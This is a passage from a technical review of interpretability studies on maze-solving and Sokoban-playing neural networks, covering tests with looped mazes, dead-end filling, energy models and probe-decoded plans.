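Neither textbook procedure alternates like this, since both eventually stop changing. The alternation may be a by-product of training, which scores only the output. The freezing test gives some support for this. With a delay of four iterations, the researchers froze different pixels at different times, so any alternation would have stopped at different phases across the maze, but the network still solved all the 9×9 mazes.

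### Following a path with attention

Networks whose recurrent state isn't a grid can look different. The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) keeps a list of neurons with no fixed places in the maze. Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuous Memory Machines* that each neuron has its own small network, which computes the neuron's next activity from its recent history. The model produces its output from synchronisation, a measure of how the activities of pairs of neurons vary together over time, with recent moments weighted more heavily.

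Regan and colleagues' Continuous Memory Machine (CMM) adds a separate long-term memory to the CTM. Both models use attention to select which part of the maze image to read at each step. In a 39×39 maze, the CMM's attention traces a path through the passages, and Regan and colleagues report that the CMM keeps the CTM's interpretable attention patterns.

This looks like someone tracing a maze with a finger. Attention moves as a single point rather than along many fronts, and side branches aren't visibly cleared.

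The moving attention doesn't show how the model chooses a branch at a junction. The researchers score individual moves as well as complete mazes, and a model that has to list its moves may attend along the path just to read them off. If the model were using attention to search, we would expect the attention to enter some wrong branches and turn back. If it never does, the choice must depend on information gathered another way.

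The method is also much less reliable than DT-Net on loop-free mazes. The CTM got 88.8% of moves right but solved only 37.4% of mazes, with a standard deviation of 38.7 percentage points over three training runs. The CMM solved 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 35.0 points, and an ordinary LSTM solved 2.7%.

### Local effects without convolution

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) are closer to the maze networks because they keep a set of numbers for every square. But they use attention, which can connect distant squares directly, so if effects still spread mainly between neighbours, training must have produced that pattern.

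Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured this on 50 mazes from Maze-Hard. Each model has two internal states, called H and L. It usually updates L several times before updating H, and it reads its answer from H. The researchers added random noise to one square $v$ and measured the resulting change $A(u,v)$ at every square $u$ on the solution path. Their locality score is the share of the total change that falls in the neighbourhood $N(v)$:

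$$L(v) = \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} A(u,v)}{\sum_u A(u,v)}$$

The neighbourhood is the square itself and the squares one move away along the path. If the change were spread evenly, the score would be about 0.026, or three squares out of a path of 115.

For noise within H, the locality score was 0.580 in TRM and 0.373 in HRM, so much of the effect stayed close to its source. Within TRM's L state, the score was only 0.032, close to that of an even spread. TRM's H state also lost its locality from one cycle to the next, with a score of 0.039. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that these models write information locally and build it into a larger solution through repeated updates.

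That pattern is compatible with a front, but the score isn't enough to show that there is one. The neighbourhood includes the disturbed square, so a high score may partly reflect noise that stayed where it was. The measurement also leaves out squares off the path, where most dead-end filling would happen.

The models' provisional answers look less like a front than DT-Net's do. The decoded output contains much of the final path after the first reasoning step, which includes several updates of both states. The internal states also change most sharply at this step. Drawing the answer only after each full step would therefore miss most of the process, and following it would require decoding the answer after each update within the first step.

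## Testing maze networks on loops and new starting points

DT-Net's intermediate answers look as though the network clears dead ends, but in a loop-free maze every candidate algorithm ends with the same path. Mazes with loops can distinguish the candidates, because value iteration and breadth-first search still find a shortest path, while dead-end filling leaves every loop in its answer. Knutson and colleagues (AAAI 2026) ran this test on trained networks. They also changed the kind of square the path starts from, and that result was less expected.

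### What a loop can reveal

Dead-end filling keeps a loop even if it lies well away from the path:

```
S a b c G
# # x # #
# # y z t
# # u # v
# # w r s
```

The only sensible route here runs along the top row, and value iteration finds it. Dead-end filling closes no squares, so it returns all fourteen open ones, including x, which only leads to the loop.

Loops like this one are especially useful for telling the algorithms apart, because a network that marks every square on any shortest path would not mark x or the loop below it. If a loop lies on the path and its two sides are equally long, however, that network will also leave the whole loop in its answer.

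To create loops, the researchers first generated a loop-free maze. They then opened each remaining wall between neighbouring grid points with a fixed probability, called percolation. A 9×9 maze has 40 places where a link can be open, and a loop-free maze uses 24 of them. That leaves 16 walls, and opening any of them creates a loop. The expected results are easy to calculate:

| Percolation | Extra openings, on average | 9×9 mazes with a loop |
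|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 8 | over 99.9% |

Textbook dead-end filling fails on every maze with a loop, so the last column, the share of mazes with a loop, is also its error rate. Larger mazes have more walls to open, so they are more likely to have a loop. At a percolation of 0.01, about 86% of 29×29 mazes have one.

### DT-Net leaves the loops in

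DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as percolation rose above zero. The scoring accepted any valid path of minimal length, so a shortest path that differed from the answer key still counted as correct. Running the network for more than 30 iterations did not change its outputs. Extra iterations would have improved the outputs if a value front had needed more time to spread, but dead-end filling makes no further changes once only loops and the path remain.

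Knutson and colleagues then compared DT-Net's outputs with those of a dead-end filling program on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolations. The two gave the same output on 98.8% of the mazes, including some where both were wrong. Since dead-end filling is wrong on every looped maze, DT-Net can have solved looped mazes only among the 1.2% where the outputs differed, which is at most about 1,700 mazes.

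Agreement with dead-end filling is most informative at intermediate percolation, where a maze has both loops to keep and dead ends to clear. At zero percolation, any correct algorithm gives the same answer as dead-end filling. At very high percolation, there are so few dead ends that a network that returned all the open squares would also match well. The researchers found near-perfect agreement across the sizes and percolations they tested, so these two extremes don't explain the result.

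The match also makes it less likely that DT-Net computes distances and only fails to choose between two routes. Many of the random loops must have been off the path, and a network that computed distances would probably not have marked them.

The second network in the study, PI-Net, comes from Anil and colleagues. It is an implicit network, which means that a resting state defines its answer. A numerical solver searches for this state, a set of channel values that applying the block again would not change. PI-Net has about as many weights as DT-Net, and its accuracy fell in almost the same way as loops were added.

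PI-Net's outputs often looked like dead-end filling's outputs with some pieces of passage missing, so exact agreement between the two was low. This happened mostly in large mazes or mazes with many loops. The missing pieces rarely left a correct path, although they might look like attempts to cut the loops.

### A start with several neighbours

In the original training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. The researchers lifted this restriction while keeping the mazes loop-free, which should make no difference to any of the textbook algorithms. Here is the ten-square maze with the start moved one square to the right:

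```
w S b x y
# # c # z
G e d # #
```

Dead-end filling closes w in the first round, because w has one open neighbour and is neither the start nor the goal. Value iteration with a discount of 0.9 gives w a value of 0.59 and b a value of 0.73, so the path read off from S goes to b. Both methods still find the correct path.

When starting points were drawn from all grid points, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 1.00 to 0.72, and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Some of the new starts were still dead ends, so if DT-Net kept solving those, its accuracy on starts with several neighbours was below 0.72. Accuracy also fell steadily as the start's number of neighbours rose.

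Knutson and colleagues observed that the mistakes were often in or right beside the start square, although sometimes large parts of the path were missing. The share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew. This fits a fault near the start better than one that could occur at any junction, because larger mazes have more junctions but still only one start.

The drawings of DT-Net's intermediate outputs suggest what the fault might be. They show a positive signal leaving the start and marking the passage as part of the path. This works if the start has only one open neighbour. In the maze above, the signal could also enter w, where it would meet a negative signal from the dead end. The network had never had to resolve such a conflict at the start.

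Swapping the colours of the start and the goal would test this explanation. The researchers mention no restriction on the goal, so DT-Net's training mazes probably included goals with several neighbours. If a failed maze has its goal in a dead end, swapping the colours turns it into the kind of maze used in training, with the same correct path. Success after the swap would mean the network had learned a shortcut specific to the start's colour.

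### How both results can be true

Knutson and colleagues claim the 98.8% agreement only for mazes whose start is a dead end, so it doesn't conflict with the failures at new starting points. DT-Net behaves like dead-end filling on mazes with dead-end starts, whether or not they have loops, but with other starts it fails on mazes that dead-end filling would solve. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the network has "approximately" learned a form of the algorithm.

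DT-Net's failures on new starting points count equally against dead-end filling and textbook value iteration, since either would have solved those mazes. Only the loop results distinguish between the two, and they strongly favour dead-end filling. DT-Net probably learned a local rule for clearing branches, combined with at least one assumption about the start that always held in training.

### Retraining with loops

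If loop-free training data allowed the network to learn dead-end filling, training on mazes with loops should lead it to learn a different method. The researchers trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with percolations from 0 to 0.99. They used DT-Net's design, a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, and a 30-layer feed-forward network for comparison. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes for every combination of maze size and percolation.

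Increasing the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for DT-Net. At that setting, about 15% of the training mazes have a loop, and dead-end filling would get those wrong. The researchers suggest that DT-Net may have switched to a different kind of algorithm that can handle loops.

The researchers could not identify that algorithm. As training percolation increased, the networks did better overall but worse on mazes larger than those in training. DT-Net trained without loops solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. The retrained networks' outputs were also less consistent, and the only clear pattern was that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. They therefore hesitate to call any of these networks algorithmic.

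The trade-off may arise because choosing between two sides of a loop requires comparing their lengths, though the study did not test this. Clearing dead ends requires only marking cells as "open" or "closed", and those marks mean the same thing in a maze of any size. Distances, however, grow with the maze, and a network trained on 9×9 mazes may learn to represent only the distances that occur in them.

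Even when trained only on loop-free mazes, IT-Net handled looped mazes better than the other networks did. In one example, it drew a valid shortest path that differed from the answer key, and in another it drew a single connected path that was too long. Training on loop-free mazes therefore doesn't necessarily make a network leave loops in its answers. The network's design or training method can make a difference.

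### Local networks that can choose a side

A network that passes information only between neighbouring squares can learn to solve looped mazes. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained such a network on Maze-Hard, where many mazes contain loops. The network has only 41,000 weights, and its walls block information. A version that learned from paths found by the search algorithm A\* matched the answer key on 86.6% of test mazes, and one that learned from breadth-first search matched it on 94.7%.

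The gap doesn't necessarily mean that breadth-first search is easier to imitate, because only the second version trained on rotated and reflected mazes. Both scores also count a shortest path as wrong if it differs from the one in the answer key. When the researchers ran each network 128 times per maze and kept the most confident answer, over 98% of the answers from both versions were valid paths.

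Etcheverry and colleagues describe the network's activity as a wave-like exploration of several paths. In one maze, the network quickly settled the stretches with only one possible route, then found a valid path, replaced it with a shorter one and ended with a shortest path. These revisions, like the behavior of Hakimi's looped model, don't fit a single breadth-first front.

The timing also doesn't fit a single front moving along the path to the start. The solution paths have at least 110 moves, but the network needed only 42 steps on average on a set of 679 mazes. Information can travel one square per step, including diagonally, so even a front that cut every corner would usually need at least 55 steps to reach the start. The network must have been working on several parts of the path at once.

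Mistakes can also show what a network is computing. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that another kind of model had only 36 failures in six runs of 1,000 Maze-Hard mazes each. Of these, 33 were wrong answers, and 31 of the 33 were valid paths that were too long, usually by two steps. DT-Net typically errs by leaving both sides of a loop in place, whereas this model keeps one side, occasionally the wrong one.

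### Adding a distance signal to dead-end filling

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, November 2026) introduced CRAM (Compact Reasoning Associative Memory), a model that shows more directly what dead-end filling lacks. CRAM assigns every possible answer an energy, which is a sum of terms for individual squares and pairs of nearby squares. It solves a puzzle by changing one square at a time to lower the energy.

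A simplified version shows how this can fill dead ends. Suppose switching a square on adds 1.5 to a total that is to be minimised, and each pair of neighbouring squares that are both on subtracts 1. The start and the goal always stay on.

- A dead end has one neighbour that is on. Switching it off saves 1.5 and loses 1, so the energy falls by 0.5 and the square goes off.
- A square in the middle of a passage has two such neighbours. Switching it off saves 1.5 and loses 2, so the energy would rise and the square stays on.

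If every open square is on at the start, the dead ends turn off from their tips inward until only the path is left. On 30×30 loop-free mazes, CRAM took 0.13 seconds to learn 18 costs that have the same effect, and it solved all 1,000 test mazes.

The starting state matters as much as the energy terms. In the simplified version, a path with five squares between the start and the goal has an energy of 5 × 1.5 − 6 = 1.5, while an answer with none of those squares on has an energy of 0. In Hoover and colleagues' learned model, the empty answer also had lower energy than the correct path in every maze they checked. The process stops at the path, rather than at the lower-energy empty answer, when it starts with all the open squares on.

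CRAM solved none of the Maze-Hard test mazes. Its procedure fails on loops, as textbook dead-end filling does, and the model had nowhere to store the distances needed to choose which side of a loop to take.

The researchers then added a hidden layer with one number $z_i$ for each open square. All these numbers start at 0 and follow the rule

$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} z_j + g_i\Big)$$

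where $N(i)$ is the set of open neighbours of square $i$, $g_i$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and $m$ is a learned number greater than 4. With $m = 5$, the goal has the value 0.2 after the first update. Its neighbour gets 0.04 after the second, and the next square gets 0.008 after the third. A square $d$ moves from the goal first receives a signal after $d + 1$ updates.

This is a value front, but the rule adds up the values of all the neighbours, whereas a Bellman backup in value iteration keeps only the best neighbour's value. A square with several routes to the goal therefore gets a slightly higher value than one with a single route of the same length. The values are still close enough to distances for choosing a direction.

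Once the hidden layer has settled, each square has its strongest link to one neighbour, usually the one nearest the goal. The looped twelve-square maze shows why this helps:

```
S a b x y
# # c # z
G e d q p
```

Square b links to c rather than x, because c is closer to the goal. Squares q, p and z link back towards d, x links to b, and y links to one side or the other. The links form a tree, so the loop is gone. Dead-end filling on this tree clears x, y, z, p and q and leaves the correct path.

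With the extra layer, the model has 29 learned numbers. It solved 999 of the 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes in each of three training runs. All three runs failed on the same maze, where six squares of a dead end along the border kept one another switched on.

The model also learned to prefer some directions over others, which it needed to do to match the answer key. Each training maze that the researchers checked had at least 512 shortest paths, and the key always contained the one found by a particular breadth-first search. Much of the extra difficulty in this benchmark therefore comes from choosing the expected path among equally short ones rather than from finding a short route.

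CRAM shows that value propagation and dead-end filling can work together in one network, with the first breaking the loops and the second extracting the path. It doesn't show that training would produce this combination, because the researchers built the signal at the goal into the design. When they instead let the model learn an input for each type of square, it solved none of 300 mazes. They say that learning such hidden quantities without advance knowledge of the task is an open problem.

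### Hidden states that never settle

The new layer always settles into a single final state. Since $m$ is greater than 4 and no square has more than four open neighbours, the largest error shrinks with each update. Discounted value iteration has the same property. If $T$ stands for one sweep, then for any two sets of values $V$ and $W$,

$$\max_s |TV(s) - TW(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |V(s) - W(s)|$$

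A process like this cannot keep alternating between two different states $A$ and $B$. If one sweep turned $A$ into $B$ and the next turned $B$ back into $A$, the largest difference between them would stay the same, but each sweep must also shrink that difference by a factor of $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ below 1, both can be true only if the difference is zero.

DT-Net's channels usually alternate between two states, even though its answer stays correct. Its hidden state as a whole is therefore not running discounted value iteration.

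However, this is weaker evidence than the loops provide, because a value map could settle in some of the 128 channels while others kept alternating. A network could also spread one sweep over two iterations, so that its channels kept switching between two phases of the same calculation after the values had settled.

The alternation can also keep a program from ever stopping. Many programs stop an iterative network when the distance between one state and the next becomes small, but this distance stays constant if the state jumps back and forth between two points. Checking the answer itself would work better for DT-Net. Zhou and colleagues also found that once the network had solved a maze, it never lost the solution.

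PI-Net's hidden state settled in every maze of every size that Knutson and colleagues examined, but its accuracy fell on mazes larger than 59×59. Running it for 3,000 iterations instead of 1,000 made no difference, so it had evidently settled on wrong answers. DT-Net, with 3,000 iterations, solved all its test mazes up to 99×99.

Some of PI-Net's errors may come from the solver. PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze when the setting for how much information the solver stores was 40, which appears to be the original value. Knutson and colleagues got much better results by raising it to 1,000. PI-Net's remaining failures on large mazes therefore don't necessarily mean that its learned rule is worse than DT-Net's.

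DT-Net succeeds without reaching a fixed point, and PI-Net can reach one that represents a wrong answer. Together, these results contradict the common explanation that such networks can solve larger problems because they learn to converge to a fixed point that represents the solution.

### Did DT-Net learn the wrong goal?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on looped mazes may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that led to the same behaviour as the intended one in training. DT-Net was meant to mark the shortest path. It may instead have learned to mark whatever remains after the dead ends are gone, which gives the same answer in every loop-free maze.

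The looped mazes fit this description well, because DT-Net carries out a recognisable procedure almost perfectly there but gets the wrong result. The researchers also wonder whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. This is plausible for dead-end filling, since a version of CRAM with hand-set costs needs only three different numbers to solve every loop-free test maze.

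But saying that DT-Net has the wrong goal adds little to the description of its algorithm. Its "goal" is just a summary of its outputs, because it doesn't choose actions to bring something about. One could equally say that it has the right goal and a method that works only in mazes without loops, since the training data fit both descriptions.

The failures with new starting points fit the description less well, because the two supposed goals still coincide in those mazes and DT-Net achieves neither. These failures look more like an ordinary loss of competence on unfamiliar input.

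IT-Net's results also fit poorly with the simplicity explanation, because it too trained on loop-free mazes but handled loops better. What counts as simplest may depend on the network and the training method. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of when a network has learned an algorithm, or of which changes to the test mazes it should be expected to handle.

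## Reading the Sokoban agent's plan from its activations

The Sokoban agent outputs its next move but not a plan, so researchers have to look for any plan in the network's activations. They first did this with linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from the activations of a trained network. For each possible answer $k$, it computes a score $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is a list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. A classifier this simple can't work out a route by itself, so if it succeeds, the activations must already contain the answer in a simple form.

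### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues expected a Sokoban planner to store its plan square by square, because what happens on a square depends mostly on the squares next to it. They trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- **Agent approach direction.** Will the agent step onto this square again, and from which direction will it come the next time?
- **Box push direction.** Will the agent push a box off this square again, and in which direction will the next such box go?

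Both questions have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could determine them only after an episode ended. The answers also change during the episode, because once the agent steps onto a square, the answer for that square refers to the agent's next visit, if there is one.

The agent was a DRC(3,3) that had trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3% of new levels. The smallest probe reads only the 32 memory values that one layer holds at one square after the last tick. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of five possible answers. A larger probe reads the surrounding 3×3 patch and has 1,440 weights. The researchers trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

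As a control, they trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself instead of the activations. They scored all the probes by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right, but its macro F1 would be below 20%. These are the averages, in percent:

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
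|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, one square | 80 | 86 | 85 | 23 |
| Agent, 3×3 patch | 88 | 89 | 90 | 46 |
| Box, one square | 87 | 93 | 87 | 25 |
| Box, 3×3 patch | 94 | 95 | 94 | 52 |

The control probes do badly because the contents of one square give almost no information about where a box on it will go. The network's activations at the same square contain this information, so the network must have computed it from other parts of the board. Reading a larger patch improves the control probes much more than the activation probes. Most of the information about a square is therefore stored at that square, although the first layer's agent probe still gains about eight points from the patch.

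Bush and colleagues also trained new probes on saved copies of the network from the first 50 million training steps. The scores rose, mostly near the start of this period, so the convolutional design alone doesn't explain them. The network began to benefit from thinking steps at about the same stage of training.

### A map, not a list of moves

Bush and colleagues also tested probes that predicted only whether the agent or a box would use a square again, without the direction. These scored only slightly higher than the original probes, so the network evidently stores directions as well as locations. Scores fell when the probes instead predicted how the agent would leave a square and how a box would arrive on it. Predicting how the agent arrives and how a box leaves fits the game better, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

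The agent does not appear to store its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. The researchers trained probes on all 2,048 memory values in a layer to predict the agent's move a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board.

The plan therefore looks more like a map covered with arrows. Each arrow shows the direction of the next move at its square but not when that move will happen. If several arrows lead away from the agent's surroundings, the map alone may not show which one the agent will follow first.

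### Plans that grow from both ends

Drawing the decoded arrows after each tick shows how a plan develops. Bush and colleagues did this for box pushes in levels they had designed to make the process easy to see. In some levels, a chain of arrows grew forward from a box towards a target, while in others it grew backward from a target. In one level, a chain grew from the lower-right target to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. Forward and backward chains could also meet and join.

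Bush and colleagues compare the process to parallelised bidirectional search because chains grew from both boxes and targets, and several could grow during the same tick. Ordinary search programs usually extend one possibility at a time.

Parallel planning is less surprising than bidirectional planning. A convolution applies the same rule to every square, so a rule that can extend one chain will extend all similar chains at once. But the architecture doesn't force the network to start from both boxes and targets, so it must have learned this in training.

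Existing arrows can also change. In one level, the first tick's arrows led a box down a corridor along the shortest route to a target. This plan would have failed because the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the side it had to push from next. Over the following ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. In another level, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, which was the only target one of them could reach. By the fifth tick, the other box's arrows led elsewhere.

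Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. The drawings also fit a simpler explanation, in which incompatible arrows weaken one another until one route dominates, and the network never assesses a complete plan.

These examples are also somewhat limited as evidence of growth. The researchers chose five of each pattern and don't say how often each pattern occurs. An arrow appears only when the probe scores a direction above "never", so a route that strengthens gradually along its whole length could look like a growing chain if the squares near its ends cross this threshold first.

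A larger measurement supports the more general claim that plans improve over time. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps (15 ticks) in each of 1,000 episodes and decoded its plan after every tick. In all three layers, later plans predicted the agent's subsequent behaviour better than earlier ones.

In a set of corridor levels, this improvement takes more thinking steps when the corridor is longer. The agent starts beside a box that it can immediately push onto a target, but doing so blocks the only entrance to a corridor with another box and target at its far end. In corridors 14 squares long, the decoded plan at first includes this push. During the thinking steps, a path grows backward from the far end, and when it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to move the nearby box out of the way. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for two-square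 corridors, two for ten-square corridors and three for 14-square corridors.

### Plans on altered boards

Bush and colleagues also decoded plans on boards unlike any in training. When they removed the agent from the board, the decoded arrows still connected boxes to targets, although in some levels the whole plan later disappeared. The network also formed plans for levels with five or six boxes instead of four. Both results suggest that the network uses a rule that starts wherever there is a box or a target, rather than relying on memorized four-box layouts.

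When Bush and colleagues added a wall that blocked a planned route during an episode, the decoded plan switched to another route in all five displayed examples. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched to it in three examples and stayed the same in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

Value iteration would have found the shorter route every time, because it recomputes every square on every sweep. The Sokoban network seems to keep a route that still works, even when a better one becomes available. Five examples are too few to show how often this happens.

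### Predicting moves fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3). Each probe read the 32 memory values and 32 output values from each of the three layers at one square, 192 numbers in total. The team used the hard set of levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, while the agent probe, which predicted how the agent would leave a square, scored 72.3%. Bush and colleagues also found fewer mistakes in box plans than in agent plans. Most of the agent-plan mistakes they saw were in the walks between pushes, which suggests that the network plans the pushes first and fills in the walks later.

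The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, while the median training solution takes 30 steps. The network's activations therefore contain the routes of boxes that the agent won't touch for a long time, not just a plan for the next push.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish such a plan from a search, which they define as generating several plans, estimating the outcome of each and choosing the best. They looked for signs of search and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this explicitly. In one level, the decoded route for a box changed during the episode, but they found no evidence of several plans present at the same time. (Their 2025 paper does show two routes for one box active together in a specially designed level.)

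They also looked for a value attached to each plan by training probes to reproduce the network's estimate of future reward. Probes given a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate. Probes given only each channel's average over the board explained 95.2% to 99.5%, but probes given single squares explained only 41.0% to 79.2%.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the successful probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent still had to visit. Each step carries a fixed penalty, so this count almost determines the future reward. They also found no pattern in the single-square predictions on the board that resembled values for different plans. These results give no sign of the value map that value iteration would produce, although a linear probe trained on the total reward could miss a map in some other form.

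### Other networks with readable plans

Networks with other numbers of layers and ticks than three of each can also form readable plans. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks per move, and a DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick. After 100 million steps, the DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new levels and the DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. Single-square probes worked well on both.

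In the nine-layer network, box plans were clearly readable only in layers 6 to 8, and agent plans only in layers 8 and 9. It also took more game steps to form a plan than the other two networks. This delay is expected if plans develop gradually, because the network has only one tick per game step.

They then probed a 24-block ResNet, an ordinary deep convolutional network with separate weights for each block and no memory between moves. Probe scores for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and scores for agent movements until about the sixteenth. The order again suggests that the network works out the box routes before the agent's path.

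Taufeeque and colleagues found a readable plan in a smaller ResNet too. A probe that read all its layers together predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for the DRC(3,3), though on easier levels. No probe on a single layer scored above 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The ResNet has no memory, so it recomputes the plan from scratch before every move, and its plans didn't improve as the episode went on.

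A good probe score is therefore weak evidence of how a network computed its plan. The final arrows are about equally easy to read in the DRC and the ResNet, even though the DRC can extend a plan over many ticks and carry it from one move to the next, while the ResNet has to produce it in a single pass.

The score also doesn't show that the network uses the plan. A probe can pick up information that correlates with what controls the agent but doesn't control it. For example, one of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes identified the next box the agent would move with an F1 of 74.2%, but altering the activations along the probe's learned direction rarely changed the agent's behaviour.

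### Single channels that hold the plan

Probes combine many activations, so the researchers still had to find where the network stored the plan. Sparse autoencoders provided a clue. These are small networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few features, which are often easier to interpret than the activations themselves. In the Sokoban network, however, every interpretable feature that Taufeeque and colleagues found already existed as a single channel. The autoencoder features for the agent's actions had F1 scores 5.9 points lower on average than the corresponding channels, and probes that combined all the channels did no better than the best single channels.

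In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues then inspected all the output channels of the same network. There are 96, with 32 in each layer. They sorted them into seven groups:

| Group | Channels | Typical activity |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Marks squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Marks squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
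| Combined path | 29 | Mixes two or more directions of movement |
| Grid next action | 4 | Marks the agent's square if its next move is in the channel's direction |
| Pooled next action | 4 | Gives the agent's next move on every square |
| Entity | 8 | Marks targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Shows no clear pattern |

Path channels are the 59 channels in the first three groups. The box-movement group has three channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. The agent-movement group has three, two, one and four for the same directions.

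Suppose a box has to move down twice and then right twice. A box-down channel is active on the first two squares of this route, and a box-right channel is active on the next two. Anyone who knows what the channels represent can read the route from them without a probe.

An active channel can have a large negative value instead of a large positive one. Channel 17 of the second layer, for example, becomes strongly negative where a box will move down. Later weights can reverse the sign, so it doesn't affect the information the channel carries.

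### How the labels were checked

The researchers labelled the channels by looking at them while the agent played, and their notes include several question marks. They checked the labels by trying to reconstruct each channel from 17 features. Five describe the current board: the agent, the floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets and empty targets. The other 12 describe the future, with a box-movement, an agent-movement and a next-action feature for each of the four directions.

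The researchers first had to align the channels with the board, because in many channels the information about a square is stored one row above it or one column to its left. For each channel, they tried every shift of up to two squares in either direction and kept the one that gave the most accurate reconstruction. About 70% of the channels were shifted, almost always by no more than one row and one column. The encoder's 4×4 kernels may be part of the reason, because a kernel with an even width has no central square.

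These shifts don't harm the network, because later kernels can correct for them. But they may have made the earlier single-square probes look worse than they should, because a probe that reads every channel at the same position picks up some values that belong to neighbouring squares.

The next table shows the average correlation, in percent, between the reconstructed and actual activations. The last column uses only the five features of the current board.

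| Group | All 17 features | Current board only |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66 | 21 |
| Agent movement and next action | 51 | 13 |
| Combined path | 48 | 23 |
| Entity | 77 | 71 |
| Unlabelled | 40 | 16 |

Adding future movements greatly improves the reconstruction of the path channels but barely helps with the entity channels, as the labels predict. (The paper's text says that the correlations in the last column are below 20% for all channels, but its own table contradicts this.)

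With a correlation of 66%, the features explain less than half of the variation in a typical box channel. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these numbers as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features can't reproduce activity that builds up gradually or belongs to a route the network later rejects. The unlabelled channels also correlate better with future features, and their correlations are not far below those of the combined channels. Some of them probably contain parts of the plan that nobody has identified.

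The researchers repeated the labelling automatically on four more networks trained from different random starting weights. They measured how well each channel predicted future moves by its AUC, the probability that the channel is more active on a random square where the move will happen than on a random square where it won't. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect prediction gives 100%. They labelled a channel if its AUC was above 95%.

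On the original network, the automatic method found three of the four grid-next-action channels and all the pooled next-action channels. Its labels for box and agent channels matched the hand labels only moderately, with an F1 of 73.7%. In the four new networks, it found 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels. The arrangement therefore recurs across training runs, though all five networks share the same design and training method.

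### Two boxes crossing the same square

A map with one arrow per square has a problem when two boxes need the same square at different times. In this part of a level, box 1 has to move right to the target T, and box 2 then has to move down to the target U. Both pass over the square s:

```
. . 2 . .
1 . s . T
. . . . .
. . U . .
```

Until the first box has crossed square s, the correct answer to Bush and colleagues' box question there is "right", so their map cannot also show the later push down from s. The network can represent both pushes because it has separate channels for the near and distant future. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction.

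In an idealised version of the example, the channels at s would behave like this:

| Channel at s | Before box 1 leaves s | After box 1 leaves s |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term right | active | inactive |
| Short-term down | inactive | active |
| Long-term down | active | fading |

Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the activations over many real cases of this kind. The long-term channel for the second push became active well before the first push, and the short-term channel became active only after it. The long-term channels for down, left and right then weakened, but the one for up did not.

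The transfer depends on the gate that controls how much new content enters a channel's memory. While the short-term right channel is active, it keeps the short-term down channel's gate nearly closed. After the first push, the right channel becomes inactive, the gate opens, and the signal from the long-term down channel can enter.

The channels' predictions fit these roles. Short-term channels have a high AUC for moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels have a high AUC for later moves, through the end of the episode. The next-action channels have an AUC close to 100%, but only for the next move.

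### From a box route to the next move

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so the box's route doesn't directly give the agent's path. The network obtains the agent's position by copying the box-down pattern into an agent-down channel, shifted up one square. The agent channels also extend their own paths, which connect the agent to the square where it can start pushing.

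Consider a column of five squares with the agent at the top, a box in the middle and a target at the bottom. The agent has to walk down one square and then push the box down twice. With the channel offsets corrected, the ideal pattern is:

| Square | Contents | Box down | Agent down | Grid next action, down | Pooled next action, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | – | active | active | active |
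| 2 | Floor | – | active | – | active |
| 3 | Box | active | active | – | active |
| 4 | Floor | active | – | – | active |
| 5 | Target | – | – | – | active |

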